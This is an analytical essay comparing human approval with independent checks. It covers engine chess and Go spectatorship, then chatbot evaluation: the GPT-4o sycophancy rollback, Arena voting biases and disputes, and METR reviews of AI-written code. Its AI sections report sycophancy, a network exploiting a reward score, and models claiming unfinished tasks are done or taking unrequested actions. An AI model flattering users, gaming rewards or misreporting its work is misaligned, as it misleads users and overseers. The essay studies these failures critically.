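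Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for that season's final between Stockfish and Leela. As in earlier finals, the engines played each opening with both colors. White won both games in eight of the fifty openings. Stockfish won with White and drew with Black in ten more, Leela did the same in one, and both games were drawn in the rest. White therefore won all 27 decisive games. In the eight openings where White won twice, the choice of position probably mattered more than any difference between the engines.

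Without this editing, a match between top engines would mostly be a long series of accurate draws, and the organisers evidently doubt that people would enjoy it. But they also choose the openings because engines might otherwise repeat whole games, and because it is hard to tell which engine is stronger from a match with hardly any decisive games. The editing is therefore only modest evidence of what spectators like.

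A draw between engines can also be exciting. In one of the Valencia games, the engine Stoofvlees sacrificed a rook for a pawn on move 20, and after that a small inaccuracy by either side would have lost the game.

Some of the credit for an admired TCEC game belongs to whoever chose the opening. The engines find the later moves, but they might never have reached such a position on their own. Someone who knows engine chess only from these games will think it much wilder than it is when engines choose every move.

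### How many people watch

Published audience figures are hard to compare because they count different things. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* reports that about 229,000 users viewed the opening stage in 2017, up 83% on the season before. Chinese-language coverage of the first game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol reached about 60 million viewers.

| Event | Audience | What the figure counts |
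|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, game 1, Chinese coverage, 2016 | About 60 million | Viewers reached |
| The same match, English online coverage | 80,000 on average; 100,000 at the peak, near the end of game 1 | Viewers |
| TCEC season 10, opening stage, 2017 | About 229,000 | Users over 24 days, from Google Analytics |

Chessdom cautions that "user" has no precise definition, since several people may share a device and one person may use several. It still concludes that TCEC rivals the top invitational human tournaments in interest. Chessdom organises TCEC, so it has a reason to say this, and the user figure doesn't support the claim well.

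The stage lasted 576 hours. If each of the 229,000 users watched for one hour, the average audience at any moment was about 400. If each watched for five hours, it was about 2,000. Both viewing times are guesses, but each user would have had to watch for about 200 hours to match the average of 80,000 for the English coverage of AlphaGo. Most of those viewers probably came because a famous human was playing in a historic match, so a match between two Go programs would have been a fairer comparison with TCEC.

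The 2017 figure is also too old to show how engine events compare with human tournaments in 2025 and 2026. A fair comparison would use the average or peak number of viewers for both kinds of event in the same year, preferably on the same platform.

### Watching humans with an engine's help

In *Observations on computer chess spectatorship*, a 2010 Marginal Revolution post, the economist Tyler Cowen thought people enjoyed a live game between humans more when a computer evaluated the moves. Few, in his view, enjoyed watching two computers play, even though computers played much better and often reached wilder positions. He found little suspense in engine games and thought one might as well look at the moves afterwards. He also found it hard to see where the losing engine had gone wrong, even with another engine's help.

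Cowen's claim about human games has held up well. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) studied 271 hours of commentary on world championship matches and the tournaments that decide the challenger, from 2013 to 2024. In 2013 the commentators used no engine and told viewers they were offering a human perspective, but anyone with a chess program could immediately see the commentators' mistakes. The organisers had worried that showing the engine's top moves would make viewers stop thinking about the game and only wait to see whether the players found them.

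At the 2014 world championship, the broadcast used a compromise that became standard, showing an evaluation bar beside the board but not the engine's best move. The bar indicates which side the engine rates as better and by how much. It swings sharply when a player makes a serious mistake, so a beginner can tell that something has happened, but the commentators still have to work out what.

Anicker thinks the bar has made broadcasts more dramatic and helped bring chess to a wider audience. This is plausible, but broadcasters also introduced faster games, heart-rate monitors and booths where players could talk to viewers during the game, and streaming platforms grew in the same years, so we can't tell from the overall growth how much the bar contributed. Broadcasters have kept the bar, which is reasonable evidence that viewers like it.

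The bar also makes commentators' opinions less useful as evidence about the moves. Anicker finds that they usually start from the engine's evaluation and quickly withdraw or soften a judgment when the bar moves against it. They may praise a move that the engine rates poorly by calling it good "practically speaking", a phrase that occurs 24 times in the commentary. So most live praise in these broadcasts can't be used to estimate how well masters recognize good moves by themselves. The problem isn't entirely new, since the audience at Deep Blue's match in 1997 could see Fritz on one of the screens.

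Cowen's claim about games between engines is harder to assess. TCEC clearly has a following beyond a handful of programmers. During the 2020 season, one video commentator covered 19 games from the Premier Division alone and another covered ten. A blogger also wrote notes on many of the decisive games in every division. McGourty found some of the 2017 games beautiful and great fun to watch, though he warned readers they might miss seeing fallible humans at the board.

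But much of this interest fits Cowen's view that people may as well look at engine games once they're over. The videos and notes cover the best games, which are selected and explained afterwards. The grandmasters who loved AlphaZero's games in 2017 were also playing through finished games rather than watching hours of live chess.

Cowen also said that only the very best engine interested him, although he didn't feel this way about human players. TCEC's lower divisions suggest that some fans also follow promising newcomers. Chessdom expected the 2017 audience to double in the next stage and grow further for the final, so interest probably rises with the strength of the engines. But the stakes also rise, as they do in a human tournament.

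### Giving the human a head start

An even game between a leading human and a top engine has little suspense because almost everyone knows who will win. A handicap can restore some of it. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, the series marked ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee, and the Korean Go channel Baduk TV broadcast it live.

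Shin chose the handicap because he thought humans can't win an even game and three stones would favor him. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Many experts said beforehand that even one win for Shin would be a success, so people had reason to be unsure of the outcome.

Early in the first game, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that the move may have lost about a point but made a month of preparation useless. KataGo won after Shin misjudged a fight. The corner move may have helped KataGo even if it was slightly bad, because it took Shin out of the positions he had studied.

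In the second game, Shin settled a quarter of the board early with a long sequence of known moves, which left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. He won by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* compares the game to a horror film in which something unstoppable keeps gaining on the hero. KataGo's steadiness added to the drama here, though it might have made a game between two engines dull.

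A viewer who took the on-screen win probability literally, however, would have thought that Shin was never in much danger in the second or third game. The probability started at about 99% for Shin. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that it dipped to 89% at one stage in the second game. In the third, which Shin won by 11.5 points, it never fell below 95%.

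But the numbers can't have been his real chances. If he had had a 99% chance in each game, he would have lost at least one of the three only about 3% of the time. An engine's estimate generally reflects what would happen if both sides played on at an engine's level, and Shin had said before the second game that he had never beaten a comparable engine in practice, even with two stones. A win probability calculated this way can show viewers who is ahead, but it makes the human's lead look much safer than it is.

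Knowing that the opponent is a machine also affects the player's confidence and choice of plan. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, says that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, the human can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. Kasparov made the same assumption in 1997 when he resigned against Deep Blue in a drawn position. The assumption is much safer against KataGo, but KataGo's trouble with surrounded groups shows that it can still be wrong.

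Shin thought KataGo didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect," he says in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). An engine that starts 18 points behind may need unsound moves that are hard to answer, as Lee did when he played his wedge in 2016. KataGo's strange approach in the first game may have been such a move, so Shin's description doesn't fit every game in the series equally well.

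Anonymous commenters on Hacker News say KataGo learned from even games against equally strong opponents, so it won't give up a fraction of a point to set a trap that a human would probably fall into. One of them thought Shin's wins looked rather boring because he deliberately kept them simple. Another said that a version of Leela trained to exploit human mistakes now beats grandmasters despite starting a knight down, and called its games amazing. The commenter gives no match results, so this is weak evidence of Leela's strength. It's better evidence that at least one spectator enjoys watching an engine set traps and play lines that shouldn't work.

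### Whether players can recognize an engine

The audience for these games knows which side is the machine. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested whether players could tell a human from a computer by the moves alone.

Twenty-four players each played eight games with five minutes per side, starting from roughly equal positions at move 10. Each faced four opponents twice: a human amateur, Maia (the network trained to play like people), Stockfish at full strength, and a weakened Stockfish that sometimes chose poor moves. The experimenter played every reply after ten seconds so that the players couldn't use its speed as a clue.

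| Opponent | Games judged human | Games judged engine | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 14 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 | 15 | 31% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 30 | 63% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 | 36 | 75% |

The players were right in 60% of the games. Answering "engine" every time would have made them right in 75%, but they couldn't have known this because the researchers had told them the proportions might vary. The players called Maia human almost exactly as often as they did the real human. They also took full-strength Stockfish for a person in a quarter of its games, though no human has ever played nearly that well.

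Players who decided they were facing a human mostly mentioned blunders and missed tactics. Those who suspected an engine mentioned great precision, refusals to make obvious captures, and moves with no clear purpose. A simple mistake convinced some players that their opponent was human and others that it was an engine pretending to be weak. Players used words such as "weird" and "odd" most often about the weakened Stockfish, probably because it mixed excellent moves with errors that people don't usually make.

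Differences in strength may explain much of this. The players had an average rating of 1564, compared with 1136 for the human opponent and about 1100 for Maia. Both versions of Stockfish were stronger than the average player. Calling the weaker opponents human and the stronger ones engines would produce the same majority verdict for all four. Eisma and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend testing opponents of similar strength.

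Stronger players seemed better at recognizing full-strength Stockfish and more likely to mistake Maia for a human. With only 24 players, both tendencies could be due to chance. If they are real, the stronger players may have learned what human moves look like without realizing that an engine could produce them.

### Enjoyment against human and computer opponents

Even if people often can't recognize an engine from its moves, being told that one is playing may change how much they enjoy the game. In *Game AI Not Fun?*, Ito (2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared players' experiences against human and computer opponents, and combined 25 results from the nine studies with suitable figures in a meta-analysis. Most of the games were either simple ones such as rock-paper-scissors or video games such as shooters, and the genres reviewed don't include chess or Go.

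People responded more strongly to human opponents than to computer opponents, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person facing a human would score higher than a randomly chosen person facing a computer about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Results varied so much between studies that the average difference in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.4. In some games, therefore, the kind of opponent may not matter.

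"Enjoyment" also covers several measures, including questionnaires, choices about whether to play again, and physical signs of excitement such as heart rate. The difference was 0.44 for motivation, which eight of the studies measured, but more than 1 for emotional arousal and for how pleasant people's feelings were. These larger figures are less reliable because only two studies measured arousal and three measured pleasantness.

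Ito concludes that merely knowing the opponent is a computer reduces enjoyment. The best evidence comes from six of the nine studies, in which researchers told people different things about the opponent while keeping the real opponent the same. A simple average of their results is about 0.46, so telling people they face a computer does seem to make a game less enjoyable. However, 14 of the 25 results, including most of the largest effects, come from two studies by the same research group in which the opponents really were humans or computers and could have behaved differently. The overall figure of 0.63 therefore probably overstates the effect of the label alone.

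Sony Interactive Entertainment, which makes game consoles, funded the work, and three of its employees advised Ito. The company would like to make computer opponents more enjoyable but has no obvious reason to want this result. Ito may also have missed studies that found no difference, because researchers often don't publish them and the search covered only English papers available through one university's library.

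### Suspense, mistakes and people to care about

Spectators don't play the opponent themselves, so they may react differently from players. Cowen's observations suggest that people find engine games dull because they feel no suspense and can't understand the mistakes. The simplest remaining explanation is that there is nobody in the game to care about.

A lack of suspense is part of the problem, since viewers can often guess the result. Viewers in the chat room accurately forecast the 2020 final, and an engine seldom loses a winning advantage. But TCEC's organisers have created more decisive games, and close results among evenly matched engines haven't obviously made engine chess as popular as human chess. Shin's games against KataGo had suspense because the handicap made his chances uncertain, but Shin's presence may also have drawn viewers.

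Mistakes that viewers can't understand must put some people off too. Haworth and Hernandez write that the gap between the engines' understanding and the onlookers' is growing, and would like to see programs that explain engine games. They note that a prize for a program that could annotate games had never been awarded. But Chessdom expected the largest audience for the final, where the engines are strongest. If unintelligible mistakes were the whole explanation, weaker engines should be more popular, because their blunders are easier to understand.

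Anicker thinks people watch human chess because players fight, suffer and may ruin a brilliant game with one mistake. The camera can show a player's face when this happens. Commentators do talk about engines as if they had minds. Anicker counts 17 cases where an engine or computer "thinks" something and 16 where one "likes" something. This is a convenient way to describe a program's evaluation, and commentators can use it without feeling anything for the program.

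Some people do become attached to engines. When Stockfish switched to a neural network in 2020, TCEC arranged three 100-game bonus matches for fans who missed the old version. The old version beat Komodo 69–31 but lost to the new Stockfish 61–39 and to Leela 59–41. A program can evidently acquire a history and supporters as a sports team does, though its supporters may partly be cheering for the people who built it.

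An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing different groups of viewers the same game. Games between two copies of Maia would be especially useful, because players in the Turing test judged Maia to be human about as often as they judged a real human to be. If viewers enjoyed a game less when they thought engines had played it, the moves couldn't be the reason. Telling some viewers the result in advance would test how much suspense matters, and showing only some of them an evaluation bar would test whether they enjoy a game more when they can see the mistakes. Neither Ito's review nor the experiment by Eisma and colleagues included spectators, so neither can establish why people watch.

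## Human approval of AI text and code, compared with independent checks

Most requests to chatbots, such as requests for advice, have no equivalent of the rules that determine who won a chess game regardless of what spectators thought of it. Developers therefore often ask people whether they liked the answer. In a few cases we can compare that approval with independent evidence, such as what happened after release, a factual check or a set of software tests.

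### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't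 describe retraining the model without the new signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may well give one when the model calls a bad plan brilliant. Training on thumbs-ups can fail in the same way as training on the chess puzzle score, which the network learned to exploit.

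Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tested it with a small number of users. The evaluations looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and now says this was the wrong decision. It finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

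The testers gave their verdict before anyone knew the outcome, which makes it better evidence than most praise for famous chess and Go moves. But this is one case, and people heard about it because the release failed. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody can tell how reliable their unease is.

The users weren't exactly wrong either, since they presumably enjoyed the answers. OpenAI said in its first statement, reposted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The buttons record only whether users liked the answers, and someone can like every answer for a month and still end up worse off.

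### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public measure of approval for chatbots is Arena, which began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names.

Arena rates chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model because counting wins would be unfair to chatbots that happened to meet strong opponents. The model gives each chatbot a strength and predicts its chance of beating another from the difference between their strengths, using the same curve as the Elo formula. Arena computes the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescales them to resemble Elo ratings.

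The method assumes that all the models can be ranked in a single order, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. In Go, the results between KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs did not follow this pattern. The votes must also be a fair sample of each model's performance, and the argument in 2025 was about whether they were.

The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, said it showed which models people prefer. Votes are the right evidence for that modest claim, but it is a problem when readers treat the ranking as a list of the most capable models.

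### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

In August 2024 the operators estimated how much style influenced voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. It estimated a weight for each term from the votes, as it did for each chatbot.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and the other three had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS measured the differences in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer whose length advantage is one standard deviation above average would beat an equally strong model's answer about 56% of the time. The same advantage in lists would raise the chance only to about 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

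Adjusting for style changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These models are now old, but voters' taste for style seems to have persisted. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style weights fairly stable in votes up to July 2025.

In another analysis, Arena had a language model classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost even to very negative answers, 54% to 46%, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them. Once Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

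These results don't prove that voters are easily fooled, since a longer answer may contain more, and a model that writes cheerfully may also write well. Both analyses used votes people had already cast, so they can't separate the effects of length and tone from those of quality. That would require showing voters the same content at different lengths or in different tones.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The researchers then had judges rate several qualities separately, including accuracy. This made the verdicts of language models noticeably more accurate but did not significantly improve those of crowds of people, perhaps because many people don't know the facts and won't look them up.

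Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, rechecked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. A checker would disagree with random votes about as often, so either the votes were almost useless for identifying the better answer, or Surge AI's reviewers and the voters wanted different things. Surge AI has a commercial reason to think poorly of free votes from the public.

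### The dispute over private testing

Meta's Llama 4 did very well on the leaderboard in April 2025, but the version Meta entered was not quite the one it released. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized for human preference.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on about two million votes. They found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and could publish only the best one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Arena replied point by point.

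| Question | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test privately? | In practice, a few preferred companies | Any developer, as long as there is capacity |
| How much does picking the best version add? | About 100 points with 10 versions in one passage, about 50 with 20 in another, both from a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive |
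| Do identical copies get different scores? | Yes: 1052 and 1069 | The gap is within the margin of error |
| Does training on Arena data help? | It raised the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge |

Arena is right about how much chance can affect scores. After 3,000 votes, luck alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would on average finish about 2¼ standard deviations, or 14 points, above its true score, which is close to Arena's figure. Two identical copies of a model, with the margins of error that Singh and colleagues report, would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four.

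But companies submit different versions of a model, not identical copies. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of one model, both of which had looked good in their own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If voters really prefer the higher-scoring version, new votes will not close that gap.

Arena says this is how the leaderboard should work, because it helps developers find their best model. That is true only if the version voters like most is the best one. A developer who tests 27 versions and keeps the favorite will tend to keep a long-winded and cheerful one, even if nobody intended that. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data helped a great deal on Arena-like prompts but had limited benefits on other tasks. This is consistent with a model learning voters' taste without becoming much more capable, although their test used a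 language model instead of human voters.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena depends on people trusting its ranking. Arena promised to say more clearly when it retires a model, and to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The provisional label addresses lucky scores, but developers still have an incentive to please voters. Willison thought the operators' first reply had ignored that incentive.

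### The leaderboard in 2026

By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. It has become a large business that sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Adjusting for style is no longer unusual. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer takes to load.

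First place in a ranking isn't necessarily meaningful, even when it rests on many votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the leader in an older set of 57,477 Arena votes by removing two of them. In both, the leading model had lost to a far weaker one. The researchers had searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and the two models competing for first place were both versions of GPT-4, so the result mostly shows that these were practically tied. On a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 verdicts to change the leader.

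Arena has added a ranking for what it calls alignment. According to IT之家, the ranking considers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. In the preliminary version, several OpenAI models are near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth and Claude Fable is ninth. Arena argues that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, and that a neutral party should check how models behave in real use.

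Ordinary votes are a poor way to find these faults. A false claim that the work is done reads better than an admission that it isn't, so a voter who doesn't check will probably prefer it.

### Knowing who wrote it

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a company's reputation can't directly influence the result, although some voters may recognize a model's style. Outside such tests, readers often know or suspect that a machine wrote a text, and this may change their judgment of the same words. Players in the studies Ito reviewed similarly enjoyed games less when they thought they were playing a computer.

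An experimenter could test whether an AI label lowers ratings by giving everyone the same story and telling a randomly chosen half that an AI wrote it. It is harder to decide whether a lower rating would be a mistake. The author's identity shouldn't affect judgments of whether the plot makes sense or the sentences are clear. But a reader of a memoir may care that somebody lived through the events, and it seems odd to call that a bias. To remove this effect, the experimenter would need to ask about particular qualities of the text as well as overall liking. If the label also lowered ratings for clarity, that would be much better evidence of prejudice.

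### Code that passes its tests

Unlike prose, code can be tested by running it and checking whether it gives the right output. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared this kind of check with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran tests that the projects' programmers had written and the model had not seen.

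The model's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of those got the main function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

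A sample of four is very small. If half of all test-passing code were fit to merge, all four pieces would still be unfit one time in sixteen. The reviewers also didn't work on the projects, and they judged the code by comparing it with the human solution.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) corrected most of this. METR hired four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

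The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

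The maintainers rejected some code over style or the project's conventions, and some because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else. They rarely approved code that had failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, METR found only one where a valid solution had failed the tests.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models. METR found weak signs that scores from maintainers were rising more slowly than scores from tests, but they nearly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

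### Where the comparison with games breaks down

In chess, people give two exclamation marks to moves that are surprising as well as strong. People who vote on chatbot answers reward polish and a cheerful tone along with whatever else they value. In both cases, approval depends partly on quality and a good deal on other things, so training or selecting a system to win approval will favor both.

However, AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning games, and it couldn't win by pleasing a judge. When people grade a chatbot's answers, the answers can influence their judgment. GPT-4o could get a better grade by making the user feel clever, without giving better advice.

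In prose, the reader's response can also be part of what makes the work good. A joke that nobody finds funny has failed, and no stronger engine could later prove it funny, whereas a Go move that everyone finds ugly may still win. Many chatbot answers need both to work for the reader and to be correct. If someone asks how to take a medicine, their reaction to the answer is good evidence of whether the explanation was clear but poor evidence of whether the dose was right. A single vote combines the two, and voters can judge clarity much more easily than correctness.

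Code can be checked independently with tests, but human judgment is more useful alongside those tests than it is alongside a chess or Go engine. When a master disagrees with a modern engine, the engine is usually right. Software tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of, and METR's maintainers found real faults in code that had passed. When a maintainer and the tests disagree, a developer would often do better to trust the maintainer, at least when deciding whether to reject something.

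Formal proofs are closer to the solved positions in a chess tablebase. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language precise enough for a program to check every step against fixed rules, and a proof with a gap fails, however elegant it is. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to decide whether the theorem was worth proving, much as Kramnik judged which of AlphaZero's chess variants were worth playing.
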